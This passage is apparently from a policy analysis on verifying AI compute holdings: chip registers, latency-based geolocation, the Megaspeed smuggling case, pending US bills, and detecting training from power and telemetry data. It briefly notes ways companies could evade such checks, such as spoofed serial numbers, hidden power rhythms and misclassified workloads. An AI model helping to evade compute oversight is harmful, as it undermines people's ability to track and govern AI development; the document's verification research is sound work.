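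Epoch's power estimates are usually accurate to within a factor of 1.4, so a site that it puts at 300 megawatts probably draws between 214 and 420. With chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, that much power would support 255,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents. A wrong guess about the chips makes the error much larger, because B200s provide about six times as much computing as H20s for the same power. An official could use such an estimate to challenge an owner who had declared a third of its real capacity, but not to detect that an owner had left out a tenth.

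Cooling equipment also goes in before the chips arrive and stays if they are removed. If a company rents one hall in someone else's data center, nobody can pick out its hall from above, and the building permit will usually name the landlord. The dataset also misses about half of the world's AI computing and is weakest on sites below 100 megawatts.

### Sales and customs records

Sales records can reveal an owner who doesn't report at all. If a chipmaker has sold a company 50,000 chips and the company declares none, an official can ask the company where they are. But Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which build them into machines and sell those on, so Nvidia's invoices often don't show the final owner.

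Customs records fill part of the gap, since an importer has to declare the goods, their quantity and their value. They are least reliable for smuggling, the case that matters most, because a smuggler can mislabel a server or not declare it at all. Even an accurate entry shows only where the chips were on the day they crossed the border.

Worldwide sales totals are too coarse for checking how many chips a single company holds. Fifty thousand of Nvidia's newest chips would be less than 1% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world total at the end of 2025, well within the estimate's margin of error.

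Since November, American officials have had another source of records. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule on remote access also adds licensing checks for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters will have to tell the Bureau about a shipment before it leaves. A licence application records only where the chips are supposed to go, so someone still has to check whether they arrived and stayed there.

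### A register of chips, and inspections

A chip register would track each chip individually. The manufacturer would enter its serial number, and at every sale both the seller and the buyer would report the transfer and the chip's new address. A company that wanted to hide a purchase would therefore need its supplier to lie as well.

Inspectors would not have to count everything. If a share *f* of an owner's registered chips is missing, and inspectors pick *n* of them at random and ask to see them, then

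chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If a tenth of the chips are missing, checking 29 chosen at random gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, and if only 1% are missing, they need to check 299 for the same chance. These numbers barely change with the size of the owner's fleet, so a few inspectors could check a company with 100,000 chips in a day or two, as long as the chips were all in a few places and the owner didn't know in advance which ones it would have to produce.

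Inspectors would also have to be sure that the chip they are examining is the one on the list. TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up* reports that smugglers have copied serial numbers from servers they bought onto other servers, and have altered the numbers that a server's operating system displays. Serial numbers are therefore poor evidence of a chip's identity. A secret cryptographic key that the manufacturer builds into each chip is much better, because inspectors can send the chip a random number and check that it returns a signature only that key could have produced.

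### Timing a reply

The same exchange can work over the internet, and then it also gives information about the chip's location. A trusted server at a known address sends the random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fiber per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so

maximum distance = 200 km × (reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2).

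Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is meant to be in the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the strait. A reply that arrives in 2 milliseconds must have come from within 200 kilometres. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds, however good the network is.

If the reply took 45 milliseconds instead, the chip could be anywhere within 4,500 kilometres. It might be in Shanghai, or in Johor on a congested network. Delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never closer, so the method can confirm that a chip is where its owner says it is, but can't prove that it isn't. A slow reply is a reason to try again from another server, and then to send an inspector.

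The distance limit has to allow for the type of link and the chip's computing time. Signals travel through air at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a regulator worried about a private radio link would take a 2-millisecond round trip to mean that the chip could be up to 300 kilometres away. Every millisecond the chip spends computing its signature adds another 100 kilometres or more to that limit. The extra distance hardly matters for telling Malaysia from China, but it does near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a 2-millisecond reply to a server there would not show which country the chip was in.

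Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could install the key in another device near the server and send the chip anywhere. A chip that is switched off or cut off from the internet doesn't reply, whether it is in a Malaysian warehouse or a Chinese data center. A rule would need to specify how long a chip can go without replying before its owner has to produce it.

A location check also gives no information about the user, so a chip could pass no matter who is using it remotely. At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, complained that Chinese developers were remotely accessing American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

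### Megaspeed's chips

Megaspeed is a spin-off of the Chinese company 7Road, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Cotton (2025) to the Commerce Department. Alice Huang founded it in 2023. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Free Malaysia Today. US officials suspect Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. She is not related to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

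**Contracts.** Reuters reviewed internal Megaspeed records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, which total US$13.3 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. The total includes customer deposits, loans and data center agreements, so it is not the value of the chips Megaspeed bought. About US$300 million of it was cloud services that one Megaspeed subsidiary sold to another, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

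Some entries are still specific enough to indicate scale. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, was listed with a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion on 615 computing systems and an order of $1.52 billion for 440. Both come to about $3.45 million per system, close to the price of one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. If the systems were these racks, the 615 would contain about 44,000 chips, or 112,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach Biden's cluster threshold at either precision if they were all in one cluster. Apex was paying to use this computing power, which Megaspeed was to supply from data centers outside China. The records don't name the end users or show any hardware reaching China.

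**Customs.** Bloomberg found in Malaysian trade records that Megaspeed had imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, contrasts this with Nvidia's statement that it stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed that June. Nvidia says the Commerce Department has since let it send parts and replacements, but $787 million of its newest chips seems like too much for that purpose. A server maker or reseller could have supplied the chips from existing stock, so the import does not prove that Nvidia broke its own ban, but it does suggest that the ban didn't keep Megaspeed from getting the chips.

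Each chip in that shipment is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the shipment equals roughly 44,000 H100s, just below Biden's threshold at 8-bit precision. If installed efficiently, the chips would draw about 37 megawatts, far below the size at which Epoch AI's satellite coverage becomes good.

Nvidia gave US officials a figure for the chips that Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg found this figure to be 50,000 too low. If the omitted chips were H100s or better, they alone would make a cluster about the size that Biden's order would have made reportable. Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. The next month it said that it had checked more warehouses and that they held the missing hardware, but it did not give a number. Nvidia also told US officials that it had visited eight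 data center operators, two of which said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

Some of the trouble may come from the supply chain. One of Megaspeed's suppliers was Aivres, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company on the US trade blacklist. Nvidia can count its own sales to a server maker more easily than the server maker's sales to Megaspeed.

*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that the US government began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. American and Singaporean officials later inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang. Singapore's police found no offence but barred her from re-entering the country, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026),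 and the investigation continues.

Indonesian police searched the premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary early in 2026, at the FBI's request. A senior Indonesian official said the police found server racks, apparently still in their packaging, but no AI chips (Soeriaatmadja, 2026, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*). The official also said investigators believe much of Megaspeed's hardware went through Indonesia to China, possibly by private jet. This is the most direct allegation of smuggling by Megaspeed, and it comes from one anonymous person. The empty racks are consistent with smuggling, but also with an unfinished data center.

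### What Huang told Congress

Jensen Huang answered questions from two House committees in private for 11 hours on 1 December. In his prepared statement, quoted in *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026), he said that Megaspeed did not divert chips to China "to the best of my knowledge". According to the Democrat Gregory Meeks, Huang had agreed under oath by the end of the day that some Nvidia chips had reached China. The committee's Republicans said he could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed.

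Two days later, in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." He acknowledged that recent press reports had raised more questions and promised that Nvidia would keep investigating. He has conceded that smuggling happens but not that this customer did it, and the two positions are compatible because chips can reach China through many sellers.

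Nobody has publicly proved that Megaspeed diverted chips. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion without finding that any had occurred. Megaspeed denies breaking any law, and Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in breach of US rules. Free Malaysia Today reports that two Chinese firms installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. If so, restricted chips reached Shanghai, but her link to the data center does not show that they came from Megaspeed's stock.

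One dispute is whether Megaspeed's hardware physically went to China. The other is how much of the hardware that stayed in Southeast Asia was used for Chinese companies. US rules largely allowed such use until last month.

### What an ownership register would have shown

None of the American reporting duties would have covered Megaspeed, because it is a Singaporean company with hardware in other countries. But if Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia had each kept a register of large clusters, and Megaspeed had filed honestly, officials would have learned by 2025 that a two-year-old company owned one of the region's largest collections of AI chips. They would also have had each cluster's address, and could have called the data center operators themselves instead of relying on Nvidia's list of visits.

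They would not have learned about Apex, because Megaspeed owned the machines and Alibaba's subsidiary was a customer. The chips in warehouses would also have gone unreported, because chips in storage aren't part of a cluster. An owner could have stored tens of thousands of chips without reporting any. If Megaspeed had split its hardware among several rented halls, each hall might have been below the threshold.

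If Megaspeed had been dishonest, it could have filed a false but plausible number. Officials would have needed a register of individual chips, with entries from the server makers, to find the 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's count. The register would also have shown who supplied the GB300s that arrived five months after Nvidia's ban, which the customs records do not establish. It would not have shown which companies were using the chips.

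The register would have helped mainly by speeding up the investigation. US investigators had suspicions in 2024 and asked for sales records in May 2025. By December 2026, they had still not published an account of where the chips were. With a list of chips and addresses, they could have started by checking a random sample.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a check of this kind. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes and criticises the revised version, which gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export or move within or between foreign countries. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether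 someone has illegally diverted a chip. The department could choose signals from the chip, on-site audits or several other methods.

Rehman, who says she has no legal training, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, and that owners who know when the auditors are coming can prepare. Her objection is sound, because the sampling arithmetic works only if the owner can't predict the sample or borrow chips for the day of the audit.

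The bill also has two large gaps as a basis for a general register. It doesn't apply to chips that stay in the United States, where most of the largest clusters are. Read literally, it also doesn't apply to chips already abroad unless someone moves them, so most of Megaspeed's stock would be exempt.

Chipmakers have opposed the bill's tracking requirements. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, says the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. However, Huang told the Senate that Nvidia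 has already deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, which makes it hard to argue that no such technique can work. The bill also requires only feasible techniques.

Nvidia has publicly objected on security grounds, arguing in 2025 that back doors or remote "kill switches" in chips would give hackers a way to attack all of its customers. This is a good argument against a kill switch, but a location check doesn't need one. The chip only has to sign a random number, which gives no one the power to turn it off or read its data. Some security risk remains, because any software that accepts outside messages can have flaws. Foreign buyers may also doubt that a government-mandated function does only what Nvidia says it does.

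Huang also told shareholders in June that data centers built with smuggled chips will fail because their owners can't get support or repairs from Nvidia, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026). Losing that support must make a data center more expensive to run. But if the report about Shanghai is right, some Chinese companies think the chips are worth having anyway.

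### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in April 2025. It would pay whistleblowers who report export violations 10% to 30% of the fines the government collects as a result, and protect them from retaliation.

An insider, such as an engineer at a cloud company, may know things that satellites and timing signals can't detect, including who the real customer is, what the machines are running and whether the inventory for the auditors was genuine. Insiders could also receive large rewards for tips. The maximum civil fine for an export violation can be twice the value of the transaction, so a tip about $100 million of smuggled chips could lead to a $200 million fine and a reward of $20 million to $60 million.

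However, the government can pay whistleblowers only after it collects the fine. A shell company in Singapore or Jakarta may have no assets left by the time investigators reach it, and then its employees would get nothing. Employees of American chipmakers, server makers and cloud providers have a stronger incentive to report because those companies can pay the fine. Nobody can measure how many violations go unreported, since a site with no reports against it may be complying or may just have loyal staff. False tips also waste investigators' time, so investigators still need records to check tips against.

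Neither bill appears to have become law by early December, and both will lapse in early January if Congress doesn't pass them first. Negotiators have been considering adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The final text of the defense bill is due this month. On 3 December, the day Huang testified in the Senate, Scott signalled support for adding a set of tougher chip export bills to it, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

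## What reported capacity says as inference grows

After inspectors have confirmed how many chips a company holds, an official still has to interpret the number. Biden's order treated a large cluster as a place where someone might train a large model. That was reasonable in 2023, but companies now use only a small part of their computing to train the models they release, and a growing part to run them.

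### Where the computing goes

Companies rarely publish how they divide their computing, so outsiders estimate it from spending. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected, and about $5 billion on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that 9.6% of the $5 billion paid for final training runs, which produced released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and other research. Final runs therefore took about 7% of OpenAI's computing spending that year.

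OpenAI might have been unusual, so Denain and Wu looked for other companies to compare. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed their research computing costs to investors. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each company's final runs as

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and a utilization of 15% to 35% for most training.

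| | Spending on R&D computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about one model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. All three figures are also shares of spending, and final runs account for a larger share of operations because chips sit idle more often during experiments. If OpenAI's other research had half the utilization of its final runs, the final runs would account for about 17% of its research operations.

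OpenAI's spending on inference has since nearly caught up with its spending on research. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2025. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, which Epoch AI describes as roughly triple the 2025 budget. The 2025 total would then be about $17 billion, leaving almost $8 billion, or 46%, for inference, up from 26% the year before.

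Anthropic's division looks similar. The company spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, according to a draft share prospectus described in *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026). Press reports used by Epoch AI put its training costs at $4.1 billion, which would be 56% of the total if both figures cover the same kinds of cost. Its spending has since grown quickly, and computing cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the published prospectus cited in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts third-quarter spending, including infrastructure, at nearly $10 billion, more than in all of 2025.

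Some inference serves the developer's own staff. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, use would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the pace can't last long, but it shows how quickly internal use can grow without any change in the number of chips.

Reinforcement learning is hard to classify as either training or inference, because producing the model's attempts at each task is inference even though the purpose is training. Denain and Wu count reinforcement learning as part of the final run when it went into a released model, so the small shares they report for final runs already include it.

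Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a theoretical reason to expect both training and inference to stay large. It argues that developers should use comparable amounts of computing for each. If multiplying either one by ten improves a model equally, a developer needs the least total computing for a given performance when it splits that computing evenly. A developer that uses much more on one can cut it back and make up the lost performance by adding a smaller amount to the other. OpenAI's early figures fitted this well. It was generating about 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a year, while a typical model trained on about 10 trillion, and training on a token takes about three times as much computing as generating one.

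If the even split persists, an official who assumes that a developer uses all its capacity for inference will overestimate inference capacity by a factor of two. One who assumes that it all goes to final training runs could overestimate the capacity used for those runs by a factor of twenty.

### A million copies

A capacity figure can also be converted into the number of copies of a model that the hardware could run. For each token it generates, a model needs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per active parameter. Active parameters are the ones that take part in producing a given token, which in many large models are only a fraction of the total. With 100 billion active parameters, each token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations. A cluster at Biden's threshold, running at 10% utilization, would then produce

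10²⁰ × 0.1 ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 5 × 10⁷ tokens per second.

That is enough to run a million copies of the model continuously, each generating 50 tokens a second, or more than 2,000 words a minute. CoreWeave's Norwegian site is about that size, and Colossus 2 could run about 29 million copies.

The result depends on several assumptions. The table changes one at a time.

| Assumption | Copies running at once |
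|---|---|
| Base case | 1 million |
| Utilization of 1% | 100,000 |
| Utilization of 20% | 2 million |
| 20 billion active parameters | 5 million |
| 1 trillion active parameters | 100,000 |
| 10 tokens per second per copy | 5 million |
| 200 tokens per second per copy | 250,000 |

The estimate ranges from 2,500 copies if every value is unfavourable to 50 million if every value is favourable. Most of that range comes from the owner's choices about which model to run and how fast. An official who knew the model would have a much narrower estimate. The total number of tokens doesn't depend on how the owner divides them among copies.

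Utilization would still be uncertain. Chips generating text spend much of their time fetching the model's parameters from memory. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference, but assume 1% to 10% in their appendix.

Memory can also limit the number of copies more tightly than arithmetic does. While a copy works, the chips have to store its context, the text it has read and written so far. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters in total, stored at one byte each, and needs 100 kilobytes per token of context. A group of 64 H100s has about 5.1 terabytes of memory, and the model takes up one terabyte. A copy working on a long programming task might need 200,000 tokens of context, or 20 gigabytes. Only about 200 copies would then fit in the group, and a cluster of 50,500 H100s could run about 160,000, a sixth of the base case.

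Many AI agents work with long contexts like this, and Epoch AI expects a computing shortage to affect such work in particular. It has also begun to rate chips for inference by their memory and the links between chips, as well as by their speed. By that measure, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A register that recorded only operations per second would have missed much of the growth. If owners also listed their chip types, officials could look up how much memory the chips have.

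A training threshold doesn't limit how many copies of a model a company can run. Suppose two companies download the same free model, and one has 16 H100s while the other has 100,000. Neither has trained anything, so a law based on training treats them alike. On the base assumptions, the smaller company can run about 300 copies and the larger one about two million. The difference matters if the copies are searching for flaws in other people's software or doing AI research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that many automated researchers could work in parallel, around the clock, for as long as there is computing to run them.

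Computing capacity limits how many tokens a cluster can process, but the amount of work done per token varies. At 50 million tokens a second, a cluster can finish 5,000 tasks a second if each takes 10,000 tokens, but only 50 if each takes a million. Better small models would let the same cluster do more work. If distillation produced a model with 10 billion active parameters that worked as well as the larger one, the cluster could run ten times as many copies. A government that used capacity to estimate an AI workforce would have to revise the conversion every time a much more efficient model came out.

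### Ord's two scenarios

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that the consequences of growing inference depend on whether developers use it to answer users or to train their next model.

Ord suggests, as a rule of thumb, that when a model answers users, ten times more inference per task has about the same effect as five times more initial training. By that rule, ten thousand times more inference is equivalent to about 630 times more training, somewhat less than the thousandfold gain in Ord's example of a model below the EU's threshold.

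Ord also estimates when the computing used to run a model overtakes the computing used to train it. Leaving constants aside, training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of data takes *N* × *D* operations, and answering *d* questions at *I* tokens each takes *d* × *N* × *I*. The size of the model cancels out, so running it takes more computing once *d* × *I* is greater than *D*. With 10¹³ tokens of data and 1,000 tokens per answer, that happens after 10 billion questions. If each training token takes three times as much computing as each answer token, it happens after 30 billion, or about 30 questions from each of OpenAI's billion users.

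If AI tasks need much more inference, new models come into wide use more slowly. The chips that trained a model can normally run millions of copies of it as soon as it is finished. If each task needs a hundred times more inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Stolen or freely published models also become less valuable, because whoever has them still needs the hardware to run them. This strengthens the case for hardware reports, since what a group could do with a model would depend more on how many chips it has.

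Inference is easy to spread across locations, which is a serious problem for a register with a threshold for each site. It matters much less if companies have to report their total holdings.

The alternative is to use the extra inference during training. A developer lets a model work on problems for a long time, trains a new version to give the resulting answers quickly, and then repeats the process with the new version. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. In each round it played 25,000 games against itself, searching through thousands of possible continuations, and then learned to predict the results of its own search. Within 72 hours it could win by 100 games to none against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it had a rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without any search it still scored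 3,055, about the level of a professional.

Ord doesn't know whether the method would take language models as far, since progress might level off early or need too much engineering. If it worked, a developer could make its best model much more capable without outsiders knowing. Ord argues that the EU's AI Act wouldn't prevent this because its training threshold requires oversight only when a company deploys the model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, cites research that interprets the Act as covering systems companies use internally, with only narrow exceptions, but finds that the practical duties for internal inference are still undeveloped. A hardware report would show that the developer had enough chips for such a programme, but not whether it was running one.

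Ord wrote when developers seemed to be getting little from training runs much larger than GPT-4's. Training has grown since then. Grok 4's training, including reinforcement learning, took about 25 times as many operations as GPT-4's. Inference has so far grown alongside training, so a regulator has to deal with both of Ord's scenarios at once.

### What the same figure hides

A million copies could be answering a bank's customers, running a tenant's model, practising tasks for reinforcement learning, or working as researchers for the company that made them. The owner would report the same capacity in every case. The last use probably matters most for AI oversight, because it could speed up AI development without any new product for outsiders to examine.

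A site's use can also change faster than any reporting schedule could track. Forlini describes Anthropic's "proprietary orchestration layer", software that chooses which work to run on which chips across several cloud providers. A quarterly report that a site was used for training could be out of date within a day. Anthropic's prospectus also warns that its cloud providers, which compete with it, might "gain insight" into its business and computing needs. If that worry is justified, the providers already have some of the information a regulator would want.

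For a company with several businesses, even the total computing capacity used for frontier AI is uncertain. Alphabet and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing capacity, but Epoch AI says it isn't clear that their AI labs use even half of it. The rest goes to cloud customers and other internal work.

Ansari proposes to fill the gap by regulating how companies run models. The paper lists 20 ways to monitor inference, verify facts about it or enforce limits on it, including watching a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It finds that 15 rely on technology that major providers already use commercially, but this assessment assumes a cooperative provider and a user of low or medium skill. None of the 20 is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are one author's judgment. A second person checked seven of them, agreed on five and differed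 by one point on the other two.

Ansari's ratings apply to models that major commercial providers run. A company that runs an open model on its own cluster has no such provider checking its activity, and fine-tuning can remove the model's safeguards. But the company still needs chips, and a hardware register could include them. A register is also much less intrusive than provider checks, since counting machines doesn't require reading users' questions. Someone running a small, efficient model on a few chips would probably escape both the register and provider checks.

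### Reporting how companies divide their computing

Chan and colleagues suggest a more direct solution. Among 14 measures of how far AI is automating AI research, their twelfth is the number of operations a developer uses for each purpose:

- initial, middle and later stages of training
- evaluation and experiments
- internal inference, such as coding and research agents
- service to customers.

The ratio of a company's internal inference to its inference for customers is of most interest. If both grow together, the company may simply be getting bigger, but if internal inference grows much faster, AI is probably doing more of the company's research.

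An official could use the division and a capacity report together to estimate roughly how large a developer's internal AI workforce is. Suppose a company has a million H100-equivalents and uses a fifth of them for internal agents. On the same assumptions as before, it could have about four million copies at work. With the capacity figure alone, the official could only place the number between zero and 20 million.

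The capacity report would also help catch false returns, because the computing a company accounts for should add up to a plausible total. A million H100-equivalents could perform at most 1.6 × 10²⁸ operations in a quarter. If their owner accounted for only 10²⁶, less than 1% of the maximum, either most of the chips were idle or the return left something out. Revenue provides another check. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about twice what it spent on computing, so a claim that much of its computing served customers would be believable. The same claim would be less believable from a company with a million chips and few customers.

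Neither check would catch a company that moved operations from one category to another, for example by describing internal agents as experiments. To detect this, officials would need technical means of telling workloads apart, or access to the company's records. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that developers might understate their use of AI in research for fear of government intervention, and that outsiders would struggle to verify the figures.

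The categories need precise definitions because even honest companies could classify the same work differently. One developer might count the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning as training, while another might count them as internal inference. The same problem arises with data that one model generates to train another. A regulator could create a separate category for both, "inference used to produce training data". The amount reported there would also be the figure most relevant to Ord's second scenario.

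Collecting the data should be relatively easy, because frontier developers track their computing closely to control costs and plan new hardware. Chan and colleagues suggest that one program could label the jobs that staff submit to a cluster, and another could label the logs of internal agents. Developers would object mainly to disclosure, since the figures would show competitors how much computing they have and how productively they use it. The paper therefore recommends that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with only industry-wide totals. Totals would protect the companies, but they could hide a sudden change at one developer, which officials would most want to notice. A regulator could avoid this by collecting each developer's figures and publishing only the totals.

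### Whether "for training AI" covers inference clusters

Ansari compares American, European and British training thresholds and finds that none creates duties for inference. Biden's order also had a separate clause on clusters, which could have covered inference hardware, depending on how one reads "for training AI" in its definition of capacity.

The phrase "for training AI" could describe what the machines can do. A cluster of 101,000 H100s can perform 10²⁰ operations per second of 16-bit training, whether it is being used to train a model or to answer questions, so its owner would have to report it. The phrase could also describe what the machines were built for. An owner who built the same cluster to serve a chatbot could then argue that it had no capacity for training AI and leave it off the register.

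The first interpretation fits the words better. A "theoretical maximum" is a property of hardware, and it would be an odd thing to measure if reporting depended on the owner's plans. The second interpretation would also be very difficult to apply, because plans change and most AI chips can do both jobs. Anthropic could switch Colossus 1 between training and inference without replacing any chips. But the order's other duties in the same section were about developing models, so a company could have made a reasonable case for the second interpretation. Chips that can only run models would probably have been exempt under either one.

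The networking condition could have excluded more inference hardware than the phrase did. Copies of a finished model barely need to communicate with each other, so an owner could fill a building with 72-chip racks that have fast links inside them and slow links between them. Under the order, each rack would have counted separately, and a rack of B300s is equivalent to about 180 H100s, less than 1% of the threshold. The owner could not have used the building for one large training run, but a company that only wanted to run models would have lost little.

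A new law could avoid the argument over purpose by using the phrase "training or running" from the Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation of its November export rule. It would also have to count all of an owner's AI chips together, however they are networked. Asking owners separately about networking could then show which of those chips could work together on a single training run.

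## Telling training from inference in a known data center

Officials can't rely on a company's account of how it divides its computing between training and inference unless they can check it against physical evidence. A hardware register shows which buildings to look at and how many chips each one holds. To find out what the chips are doing, officials also need measurements, preferably from equipment the owner doesn't control.

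### The rhythm of a training run

When thousands of chips train one model, each chip uses its own share of the data to calculate how the model's parameters should change. The chips then exchange and combine their results, and normally none starts the next step until all have finished. They draw about 30% less power while exchanging results than while calculating, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second.

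When chips run a finished model for customers, their power use doesn't rise and fall together, because requests arrive and finish at different times. The difference from training is easiest to see at large sites. If 10,000 chips each vary by 300 watts in unison, the site's power swings by 3 megawatts. If they vary independently, most of the variation cancels out, and the typical swing is about √10,000 × 300 watts, or 30 kilowatts.

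*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector for this rhythm, tested on simulated data because companies keep power measurements from whole facilities private. The simulated site gives 90% of its AI power to one main job and the rest to four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs. The main job is either a large training run or inference, and the detector has to identify which from five minutes of readings at the site's power meter.

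The rhythm of a real training run drifts because one overheated chip or congested link slows every step. The detector therefore cuts the recording into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, and looks for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from piece to piece. When set to raise a false alarm on 1% of inference recordings, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, even when the rhythm drifted a lot. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 59% once the rhythm drifted slightly.

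The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. A meter taking one reading a second detected only a third of the runs. The equipment is still modest, and a site might need only one or two such meters.

If 1% of five-minute periods gave a false alarm, an honest operator would set off about three a day, because a day has 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the evidence from successive periods, and their combined test gave a false alarm on only 3 of 2,000 simulated days. Even the best method of hiding training left only 13% of runs undetected after a day, and it nearly doubled the computing needed for the same result.

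These figures still need confirmation at a real site. Published measurements support the simulation of training, but the researchers have not checked their own simulation of inference against recordings. The detector also responds to the rhythm whatever causes it. A company that runs a model over a huge batch of documents may produce a similar rhythm, and a site with permission to fine-tune models certainly could. Some companies may install batteries to protect the grid from the swings, which would hide the rhythm even if they had no intention of hiding it. An inspector would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

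### Measurements from individual chips

Cloud providers can also look for signs of training in data that chips and servers already produce, such as power draw, memory use and network traffic. Ansari cites a classifier that identified AI training with 95% accuracy on records from the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster. That result is old, and the jobs were tiny by the standards of frontier AI.

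Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used newer hardware in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded about 1,400 runs on nine kinds of Nvidia chip, from a laptop's graphics card to the B200, reading nine built-in counters once a second. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, without access to the code, data or model. It also worked fairly well on data center chips it had not been fitted to.

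Even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the jobs it flags if training jobs are rare. The classifier recognised 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other jobs. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training. The classifier would flag about 99 training jobs and 300 others, so about three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. The provider could require stronger evidence before flagging a job, but would then miss more training jobs.

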